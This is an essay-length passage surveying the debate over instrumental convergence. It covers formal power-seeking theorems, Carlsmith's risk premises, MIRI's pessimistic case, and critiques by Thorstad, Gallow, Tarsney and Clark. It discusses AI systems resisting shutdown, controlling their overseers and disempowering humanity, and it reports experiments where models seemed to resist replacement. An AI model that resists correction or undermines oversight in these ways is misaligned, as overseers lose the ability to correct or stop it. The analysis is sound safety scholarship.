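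Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it gets whatever reward that state has, and its power is 1/2. An agent that can move straight to any of three states and stay there picks the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4.

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If shutdown were the only state that ever earned a reward, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a claim that holds whatever reward function one starts with. They consider all of a reward function's permutations, which are the versions made by swapping which states get which rewards. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many permutations strictly favour that action as strictly favour the alternative.

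The proof depends on a symmetry. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, so that some swap of states would turn every left-hand option into a right-hand one. Applying that swap to a reward function that favours left gives one that favours right. Different left-favouring functions give different right-favouring ones, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

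By this definition, "most" can mean exactly half. If the right also has a useful option with no counterpart on the left, then right has a strict majority for at least some starting functions, but the theorem doesn't show how large that majority is.

### An example with four outcomes

Suppose a household robot can either let its owner switch it off or stay on and settle in the kitchen, the garden or the workshop. The four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot picks the one worth most. In the first row below, shutdown is worth most. Each of the other rows swaps the value of shutdown with that of another outcome.

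| | Shutdown | Kitchen | Garden | Workshop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap with kitchen | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap with garden | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap with workshop | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Stay on |

There are 24 ways to assign four values to four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest value, 4, in six of them, because the other three values can be arranged in six ways. In the remaining 18, the robot does better by staying on. Swapping shutdown's value with that of each other outcome turns each of the six assignments that favour shutdown into three that favour staying on, and no two of the six produce the same one.

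With n outcomes open to a robot that stays on, there are (n + 1)! assignments and n! of them favour shutdown. The share that favours staying on is therefore

n/(n + 1)

which is a half when n is 1, 90 per cent when n is 9 and 99 per cent when n is 99. The robot needs no survival instinct for this to happen. Shutdown is a single outcome, and any one outcome is unlikely to be the best of a hundred if all the assignments are equally likely.

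But developers don't assign values at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. An owner who wants a robot that shuts down on request is looking for one of the six.

The share also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If the kitchen counts as two outcomes, one by the sink and one by the stove, the share rises from three-quarters to four-fifths, even though the robot is the same. The formula treats the two halves of the kitchen as though one could easily be the best outcome and the other the worst.

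The example also assumes that the robot loses no value by resisting shutdown. If resisting the owner used up 1.5 units of value, the robot would no longer resist when shutdown was worth 3, so it would resist under 12 of the assignments instead of 18. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow, David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have each asked how much the general argument can show about real systems.

### From the example to shutdown

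Turner and colleagues' main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only where such an agent ends up affects this average, since any finite stretch of time makes no difference to it. The agent tends not to stay in any particular state forever if others are available. Designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so the agent tends to avoid it. In the game Pac-Man, a player that moves towards a nearby ghost dies and reaches a single "game over" state, whereas one that moves away can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

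The result is about where agents end up, so it does not show that they will take every opportunity to gain power on the way. In one of the researchers' examples, going to the more powerful state is a detour under most reward functions. They also assume that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which state it is in and acts perfectly. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they had no formal account of when one agent's pursuit of power reduces anyone else's. This gap matters a great deal for the standard account, because a robot could keep its own options open without reducing its owner's.

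*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites this work for a "statistical tendency" towards power-seeking across possible objectives. It also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. Although their goals were opposed, both sides found it useful to control objects, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But each side was using the objects to win the game it had trained on, not to gather power for general use.

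### Beyond optimal agents

Real AI systems are not optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It covers any decision procedure with a setting that someone could change, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if one fixed rearrangement turns every setting that leads to shutdown into one that leads to staying on. If there are n such rearrangements, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutdown. This gives the three-to-one ratio in the robot example.

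Many procedures meet the condition. A robot that always chose the outcome with the lowest value would also stay on in 18 of the 24 assignments. One that picked an outcome at random would stay on three-quarters of the time, whatever the values were. A robot built to shut down regardless of its setting would not meet the condition, so the theorem would not apply to it.

The theorem covers many ways of choosing an outcome, but it assumes that the system can reach the outcome it chooses. Even a robot that picks an outcome at random needs this ability, though it is odd to describe such a robot as seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish driving to a randomly chosen destination from turning the steering wheel at random.

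Whether the agent tends to survive depends on what the setting controls. Suppose the player in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves, and every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If the reward is attached directly to moves, four-fifths of the possible rankings put a fatal move first, so the agent tends to die. If the reward is attached to where the agent is later in the game, most reward functions favour climbing down, because the agent can reach far more of the game alive. The same mathematics therefore predicts survival only for systems that choose between long-run outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli think systems that choose between actions directly are less worrying, but also less useful.

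They also expect better training methods to make systems more retargetable. DQN, an older learning method, explored so poorly that it never left the game's first room, and no change to the rewards could have made it leave. A later method, Go-Explore, can find its way around the whole level, and changing the rewards changes where it goes. On this view, today's systems may be harmless because they couldn't learn to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes even if they were rewarded for it, just as DQN couldn't learn to leave the first room.

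Turner and Tadepalli suggest, as speculation, that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning may come to pursue goals of its own, and that different rewards would produce different goals. If so, most rewards would produce systems that tend to seek power. But they acknowledge that a reward shapes a system's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. It is also unclear what one would permute in a language model trained on human writing and human ratings. Nobody trains such a model by choosing at random which states of the world to reward, and people express disapproval of many ways of getting power in the writing it learns from.

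The theorems give some support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals about outcomes, but much less to the claim that training will produce a system with such goals. Even if it did, a tendency to seek power would be no cause for alarm in a system with the right goals. Turner and Tadepalli mention a map-making robot that prevents itself from being deactivated, as its owners want.

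### Carlsmith's six premises

An argument for catastrophe has to cover much more than incentives. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set the deadline at 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

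The argument concerns what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning they have a reasonably accurate model of what they could do by gaining power over people.

| Premise | Probability | Does it use convergence? |
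|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | No |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | No |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | Yes |
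| 5. This will go so far as to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | In part |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | No |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

Convergence matters most in premises 3 and 4. If power is useful for nearly all objectives, many different mistakes in a system's objectives lead it to seek power. If only a few odd objectives had this effect, developers could avoid them and get the rest slightly wrong without creating a power-seeking system. Both premises also depend on the first half of the standard account, because Carlsmith counts only power-seeking that results from problems with a system's objectives.

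Premise 5 uses convergence to explain why the damage might be hard to contain. Unlike spreading nuclear contamination, a strategically aware system with a conflicting objective might plan how to avoid being contained. Whether it would succeed depends on how capable it is, how many such systems there are and how well people respond. Carlsmith gives premises 3 to 5 a combined probability of about 10 per cent, so most of his doubt about the argument comes from the premises that use convergence.

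Carlsmith tries not to rely on utility maximisation, because a system that makes plans and understands power could have a reason to seek it even if its preferences were too messy for any utility function to describe. He also doesn't assume, as the paperclip story does, that AI improves overnight or that one system takes over the world. He takes seriously the comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. But he calls it far from airtight, because people will control many aspects of how AI systems develop, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

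### The case as its defenders now make it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the problem for two decades, is far more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 per cent if governments do not intervene aggressively. Its argument is about superintelligent systems. Long projects run into unexpected obstacles, so a system useful enough to finish them must be good at finding ways round obstacles and must not give up easily. According to MIRI, this is essentially what it means to have a goal, and it does not require anything like human desires.

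The main example is the chess program Stockfish, which takes pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win. It changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes, and it never holds back. MIRI expects a superintelligence to act the same way in the world, treating people who get in its way as obstacles, along with any attempt to change its goal or shut it down.

The argument also requires a system whose planning covers the relevant parts of the world, because otherwise its reasons to seek power cannot affect its behaviour. Stockfish will sacrifice a queen to avoid checkmate but does nothing to stop anyone unplugging the computer, because its calculations cover only the board. This is why Carlsmith makes strategic awareness part of his definition. Systems that operate computers and manage long projects have to know far more about their surroundings than a chess program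 does, so MIRI can reasonably reply that AI systems' planning will cover more of the world as they become more useful.

The second part of MIRI's case is that a superintelligence will probably have the wrong goals. Developers train a neural network by rewarding behaviour, and they cannot directly install a goal or check that one is there. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. Those tastes were good proxies for nutrition until people invented junk food. The comparison shows that training on a simple target can produce goals that differ from it. It is weaker evidence about how much an AI's goals will differ from its training target, since developers can choose the training data, test the result and try again. MIRI replies that tests on a system with no real chance of taking over reveal little about what it would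 do if it had one. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly. People live on air, water, food and sunlight, which involve matter or energy that the system could use for something else. People could also build a rival superintelligence, so the system has a reason to remove them while it can. Even if people posed no threat to it, its factories could make the planet too hot or too polluted to live on.

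Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners, because under the law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that this fails when one side has more to gain by overpowering the other. People, for example, did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived. The answer is persuasive if the superintelligence is already so far ahead that it could take over with little effort or risk, but trade may well be the better option if several AI systems and human governments still have comparable strength.

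In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make much the same case to a general audience. They argue that training gives a system preferences nobody chose, and that a superintelligence acting on almost any such preferences would cause human extinction. They conclude that nobody should build one with anything like present methods.

Other defenders are less certain. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the probability of disaster at between 5 and 50 per cent, depending on his mood. He thinks training a system to pursue long-term goals is likely to make it protect itself as a side effect, and he cites experiments in which models seemed to resist replacement. He stresses that a good goal would not prevent this, because a system meant to make scientific discoveries will make more of them if nobody switches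 it off.

Todd says a system might protect itself in order to achieve something else, or because it has come to value its survival for its own sake. He says people in AI safety call both instrumental convergence, but the second is a new final goal. It would be an instance of the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe, in which training treats a means as an end. Convergence could make that mistake more likely, because a means that helps with thousands of training tasks will earn reward in all of them. A system that valued survival in itself would still have a reason to protect itself after finishing a task, whereas one that protected itself only to finish the task would not.

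### How a wrong proxy and convergent goals combine

In the standard account, a system is dangerous because its objective conflicts with what people want and it has a reason to stop them from correcting it. Either problem is much less frightening without the other. A system with a bad proxy and no interest in power does harm until someone notices and turns it off. A system that seeks power to do what people really want might worry them, but it would use the power on their behalf.

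The earlier example with two goods shows how instrumental convergence and proxy maximisation combine. If the person reaches for the off switch at five units of each, when she is best off, the assistant that maximises x could still gain another four or five units of it. This gives it a reason to resist, which we can show without counting permutations of its objective. Someone who wants to switch off a system because maximising its proxy has begun to do harm will usually want to do so while the proxy can still rise, so the system will usually have a reason to resist. An assistant designed on Russell's principles would be an exception, since it would treat her reaching for the switch as evidence that x was not all she wanted.

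Power also affects how much harm a proxy can do. When the law guaranteed the person one unit of y, she ended up better off than she started, with a true value of 2.20. An assistant that could get around the law and reduce y to 0.1 would leave her worse off. Neth's condition for a harmless proxy is that the things it omits cannot fall very far. This condition may therefore hold for a weak system but fail for one that can remove the protections.

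The assistant could also look for more resources. If it took 90 units from the neighbours and still had to leave her one unit of y, it would reach 99 units of x and her true value would rise to about 4.60. A proxy can therefore look excellent to its user because other people, in this case the neighbours, bear the loss.

But getting round the law would gain the assistant only 0.9 units of x on top of the nine it already has, though the person would lose nearly everything she valued. If breaking the law is difficult or might get the assistant switched off, so small a gain may not justify trying. Taking the neighbours' resources would gain it 90 units, so a system whose objective keeps rising with more resources has a much stronger reason to take risks than one that already has most of what it can use.

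## The case that convergence does not lead to catastrophe

A chess robot whose goal is to keep playing has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Several philosophers accept this but still think the argument for catastrophe fails. People often have a reason to do something and never do it, because they have stronger reasons against it or because it isn't worth the trouble. The same could be true of an AI system with a reason to seek power.

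### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three increasingly strong claims that writers on the subject often conflate.

1. Power would help with many goals. It would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

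In his thesis, Bostrom asserts the first claim and infers the second from it. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe also depends on the third, because a system does not disempower humanity if it seeks only a little more computing time, or stops when seeking more would hurt someone.

Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might sometimes compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. The first claim is true of him and money, and so is a mild version of the second, since he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. The third is false of him and of nearly everyone else. Few people would rob a bank, and even fewer seek control over humanity, partly because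 they expect to fail but also because most of them would find world domination unappealing.

A defender of the standard account could rightly point out that Thorstad has described an agent with good values, and that the paperclip machine has no scruples about robbery because its utility function counts only paperclips. But the machine's lack of scruples is an extra assumption, which the usefulness of money or power does not support. The defender has to show separately that AI systems will care so little about people that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get what they want.

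### How misaligned a system would have to be

Some misalignment is almost certain but would do very little harm. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to support the third claim. A system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might give that harm a reasonable weight but value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

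Thorstad doubts that training will produce AIs that exploit gaps in their instructions. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and asked whether it would consider doing this. It said no, explaining that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that language models understand what people mean too well to exploit such gaps.

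Thorstad has a similar answer to goal misgeneralisation. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But the agent was a very simple system. A model trained on text about nearly everything can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems learn from more varied situations.

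The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence about the model's motives. It shows that the model could identify the answer people would approve of, but under the orthogonality thesis, a system could do this without being motivated by it. A model may also discuss a plan sensibly in a chat but behave differently when it has a long task to finish.

Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he asks how small errors would lead to enormous ones. In the earlier model of limited resources, this can happen if the objective omits a good entirely. But an assistant that valued both goods, and gave one twice its proper weight, left its user only slightly worse off. Instrumental convergence cannot establish whether training is more likely to omit human welfare or to give it the wrong weight.

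### What the theorems leave out

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues hold for most reward functions, so they might seem to avoid the problem. Thorstad has three objections to using them in an argument for catastrophe.

Thorstad points out that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. A result about shutdown does not show that a system will try to disempower humanity, although if it did try, it would matter a great deal whether people could switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the system would gather resources at others' expense, perhaps to keep its options open. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce its options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. He adds that "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to benefit humanity, save the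 whales or drink green tea.

His next objection is a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. The household robot, for example, had four possible outcomes, including shutdown. If 97 ways of counting sheep replaced shutdown, the robot would count sheep under 97 per cent of the possible assignments of value.

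If this worked, people could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it did not, the likely reason is that any sophisticated agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but it means that we can infer little about an agent's preferences from the number of states, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown depended on that inference.

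The best reply is probably to count only outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about. Counting sheep would then be a single outcome, while an agent free to act in the world would still have many. This seems reasonable and keeps some of the original conclusion. But it relies on an assumption about which differences agents care about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such assumption.

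Thorstad's last objection is that Turner and colleagues show what happens under most ways of swapping values between outcomes, but an agent acts on the values it has. The swaps are relevant only if the agent could easily have had the swapped values.

Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If the values of helping and robbing were swapped, he would rob her. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, 18 put a crime first. This is three-quarters of the assignments, the same proportion that favoured staying on in the household robot example. Yet Thorstad does not think he had a three-in-four chance of growing up to be a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not raise his chance. He thinks that a superintelligence with an imperfect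 moral education would likewise not need luck to prefer its own shutdown to the disempowerment of humanity.

The comparison assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as genes and upbringing shape a person's. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is true. The theorems do not cover this question, because nothing in their model learns.

### What randomly drawn desires favour

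Thorstad objects to treating an AI system's goals as if they were drawn at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants this assumption and asks what follows from it. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose basic desires are random and who always acts on them in line with standard expected utility theory.

Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. These are only biases, so she will often choose against them.

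The household robot illustrates the bias against chance. Suppose it can go to the kitchen, go to the garden, or toss a coin that sends it either to the workshop or to shutdown. The four outcomes are again worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Without a bias, the robot would toss the coin a third of the time. But the toss is the best option in only four of the 24 assignments and ties for best in another four, so a robot that breaks ties at random tosses the coin a quarter of the time. It tosses the coin less often because an average of two outcomes is less likely to be extremely good than a single outcome is.

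This bias can conflict with the one towards keeping options open. An early choice that leads to many later ones is part of more possible plans, so it is more likely to be part of the best plan. But it also leaves the agent knowing less about where it will end up. Discussing a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a particular decision.

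Gallow's finding about desires agrees with Bostrom, but he finds no general bias towards survival. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we should not give better than even odds" to Sia's making choices that promote survival. In the standard account, by contrast, almost any agent resists shutdown.

The biases Gallow finds may be weak partly because of how he randomly draws Sia's desires. He treats the value of each possible world as independent of the value of every other, so how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes an almost identical one. Recognisable goals link the values of different worlds. An agent that wants paperclips will rank two worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, and it will have a use for steel in nearly every world. Goals with this structure could produce much stronger convergence than random ones.

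Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal when the time comes to pursue it. For example, a chess robot that stops caring about chess makes no mistake if it then stops playing.

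This argument seems right about Wednesday but is less convincing about Monday, when the robot still wants to win games and knows that an engineer is coming to change its goal. Locking the door would then help it win more games, just as charging its battery would. The argument is therefore better evidence that an agent may let its goals drift than that it has no reason to resist a change it foresees.

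The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin writes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal, which Bostrom does not explain. On a probabilistic view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. On a fit-based view, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the goal describes. Sharadin argues that neither view supports the conclusions about danger that people draw from convergence.

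Anyone who says that an action promotes a goal by making it more probable must say what the action is being compared with. Suppose a chess robot has a 90 per cent chance of winning a tournament if it does nothing unusual. Seizing a data centre would raise this to 91 per cent, and asking for more computing time would raise it to 95 per cent. Seizing the data centre promotes winning compared with doing nothing, but the robot still has no reason to choose it over asking. A goal can therefore make power useful without making it worthwhile to get power violently. An expected-utility maximiser avoids the puzzle about promotion because it picks the best of its options, but the argument for catastrophe must then say what the other options are.

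### How much depends on the distribution of goals

In the same discussion of his draft, Gallow said that objections should target the way he spread probabilities over Sia's desires, and he asked critics which distribution they would use instead. That choice can reverse the result even in a very small example.

If each of the household robot's four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, the probability that it prefers to stay on is 3/4. Now suppose that training makes shutdown ten times as likely to rank first as each of the other three. The chances of ranking first are then in the ratio 10 : 1 : 1 : 1, so the probability that the robot prefers to stay on falls to 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The theorem remains true, because the robot's options have not changed and most permutations of its values still favour staying on, but it no longer indicates what the robot will probably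 prefer.

More generally, if training makes shutdown k times as likely to rank first as each of n other outcomes, the probability that the robot prefers to stay on is

n/(n + k)

| How many times likelier shutdown is to rank first (k) | With 3 other outcomes | With 99 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99% |
| 10 | 23% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

Across the table, the same training helps much less as a robot's options increase, which would worry anyone who expects future systems to have far more options than present ones. This result depends on holding k fixed as n grows, which assumes that every new option gives training another chance to go wrong. Thorstad's example of the old lady suggests that this assumption is often false, since someone who has learned not to hurt people does not become more dangerous each time he hears of a new crime.

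If a robot learns a general preference for shutting down when its owner asks, k should grow with n, and the probability does not have to rise. If it learns only about the situations its trainers thought of, unfamiliar outcomes will add to the risk. People who disagree about counting arguments largely disagree about which of these cases describes training.

A 3/13 chance that the robot prefers to stay on would not be reassuring if staying on meant catastrophe. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand with three other outcomes, training would have to make shutdown about 3,000 times as likely to rank first as each of them. But these probabilities concern only which outcome the robot likes best. A robot that would rather tidy the kitchen than switch off is not necessarily willing to fight its owner over it, let alone disempower humanity.

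### What Tarsney proves

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the critics have found real gaps but that the original idea contains some truth. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he tries to state that truth with fewer assumptions than earlier theorems made. For instance, he does not assume that the agent collects rewards step by step.

He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Any plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery, a list of the probabilities of the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

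Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that an observer knows nothing about what it wants. Any assignment of utilities is therefore as likely as the same assignment with the outcomes swapped, and every assignment is possible except those that make the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He then considers four ways option A could give an agent more power than option B.

| Lotteries available under A | What an agent with unknown goals does |
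|---|---|
| All of those under B, and some others | It is more likely to choose A |
| All of those under B, with room to go further in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| All of those under B once some outcomes change places, and some others | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| All of those under B once some outcomes change places, with room to go further in every direction | It is more likely to choose A |

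In the first row, the agent loses nothing by having extra lotteries, and for some goals one of them will be the best. In the second row, the agent can improve under A on whatever lottery it would have chosen under B by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. More money or computing power might have this effect, since either can help with almost anything.

Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, since being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up is obviously useful. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but thinks they are still informative, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will run at least a small risk to reach it. The results also cover some items on Bostrom's list, such as survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If a surviving agent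 could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option the destroyed agent has, and usually more.

Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation, and the idealisation is doubtful in the case that matters most for safety, when an AI resists shutdown. If a robot refuses to let its owner switch it off and then stands idle, the future still differs from one in which it let her, because she is now frightened and may call the police. Surviving by resistance rules out some outcomes that shutdown would have allowed, so it doesn't simply give the robot more options.

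Tarsney points out that in most real choices, like this one, each option closes off something that another leaves open, so the first two rows of the table will rarely if ever apply exactly. The other two rows cover more choices because they disregard which particular outcomes an agent can bring about, but many pairs of options still have no ranking in any of the four senses. He proves that without further information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of options can predict which of any two the agent is more likely to choose, so no better definition could fill all the gaps.

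His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four outcomes, option A lets the agent rule out one, and the other three are then equally likely. Option B lets it pick a favourite, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. With A, it can avoid the bad outcome and be sure of 1, whereas B gives it an expected value of only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It can expect at most 1/3 with A, but 1/2 with B. Neither option is more powerful for both agents, so an observer who does not know which kind of agent is choosing cannot say which option it will probably take.

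These gaps matter less to an agent that might gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser prefers any other position, since absolute power would let it get whatever outcome it likes best. Real agents will not reach certainty, but near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about a superintelligence with a good chance of taking over than about AI systems in a world like the present one. Even the most powerful people now have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet private life.

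This part of his argument does not depend on random goals. Even the robot trained to prefer shutdown would not object to absolute power, but it would use that power to switch itself off. This fits Thorstad's point that wanting to be well placed to achieve one's goals can be harmless. Thorstad's bank robbery example also suggests that if an agent cares how it gets power, the power it gains by force is never quite absolute, because the agent cannot then bring about a history in which nobody used force.

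Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power will also try to take it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the rest. When agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of others'. The standard account assumes that people and AI systems are in that position, so it still depends on how far their goals conflict.

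He also says that he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. But he thinks that exact probabilities may not matter much, since a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That seems right, but the 50 per cent figure would need support, and Tarsney's theorems do not provide it for systems whose goals come from training.

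### The price of being overruled

Clark tries to do without any distribution over goals. If an agent's goal takes time to achieve and people can stop the agent before it finishes, it can expect to achieve less of the goal. For example, suppose that finishing a project is worth 100 to an agent and being stopped halfway by people is worth 50. A 10 per cent chance of being stopped halfway then lowers the agent's expected result by 5. The size of the loss depends on the goal, but there is a loss for any goal of this kind, so Gallow's doubts about how to draw goals at random do not affect the argument.

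The argument that convergence leads to catastrophe applies only if the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in having people correct the goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. An assistant built on Russell's principles does not meet the first condition, because it is unsure what people want. The argument also does not apply to a robot whose main goal is to shut down when asked, because it does not need to keep running.

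Even where the conditions hold, the agent may accept its loss. If it would lose 5 units of utility under human control but 10 by avoiding that control, it does better to accept control. It might also lose less by complying with people, influencing them or making itself indispensable than by removing them. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an effect but not its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". This is close to Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it regardless of what must be given up.

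*The Veto Variable* makes the new claim that a good goal does not remove an agent's incentive to control its overseers. An agent whose goal is human welfare cannot achieve it by killing everyone, but it might still gain by ensuring that the people who could overrule it never do. There may be very few of these people. If 800 people out of eight billion can stop the agent, they are one ten-millionth of the population, and harm to them barely affects the total welfare that the agent is trying to raise. On Clark's simplest assumptions, concern for these overseers deters the agent only if their share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would gain by controlling them. In this example, the agent would be deterred only if it would gain no more than one ten-millionth of its goal.

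This calculation assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare and that only the overseers suffer when it controls them. The second assumption is hard to accept, because other people rely on the overseers to notice mistakes and might be badly harmed, or at least horrified, if the overseers could no longer act. The calculation also assumes that the agent places no value on having anyone correct it. Clark regards this assumption as the most promising place to intervene, because an agent that expected human oversight to improve its results would have a reason to protect that oversight, however few the overseers were. Clark notes that it is disputed how many real systems treat their goals as settled.

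### Whether the concept predicts anything

Arepo (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2026. Arepo argues that the concept has always been so vaguely defined that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the world, and suspects that nobody can repair it. Even on the most charitable reading, Arepo thinks, it predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. Arepo adds that sweeping claims made before there was any evidence, as this one was, have seldom turned out to be true.

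Arepo does not claim to be an expert and calls the essay a work in progress, but thinks that people in AI safety and effective altruism still rely on instrumental convergence, often without noticing. One example is their interpretation of the attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If observers can describe almost any bad behaviour afterwards as a search for power or resources, the description explains little about what happened. Arepo wants a framework better grounded in evidence, and worries that the present one leads people to neglect better causes and may even encourage warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

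Critics are right that Bostrom's original wording is vague. "A wide range" of goals could mean half of them or nearly all, and the thesis doesn't specify how much an agent would give up for power. But "incoherent" is too strong. Tarsney's definitions are exact, and Clark identifies a loss that follows from simple premises about any goal that takes time. The view that capable systems seek power by default is also open to counterevidence. It would be seriously weakened if systems with long-term goals regularly passed up safe and easy chances to avoid shutdown.

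Arepo's complaint about prediction is harder to answer, because the exact versions gain precision by making more limited claims. Tarsney's results do not rank many of the choices an agent might face, and Clark does not quantify the incentive. Forecasting what a particular system will do requires knowing its goals, how its other options compare, and how much it would risk for a better position. Finding these out requires studying the system and its training.

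## Whether trained AI systems behave like goal maximisers

Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about machines whose designers would give them a goal directly. Developers of language models instead train a model first to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing, then on people's ratings and, increasingly, on long tasks that a program can mark. If the standard account fits such a model, it should try to maximise whatever its training measured, even when its developers would object. It should also try to keep running, gather resources and obstruct correction whenever doing so helps it towards that goal.

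### What models learn from text

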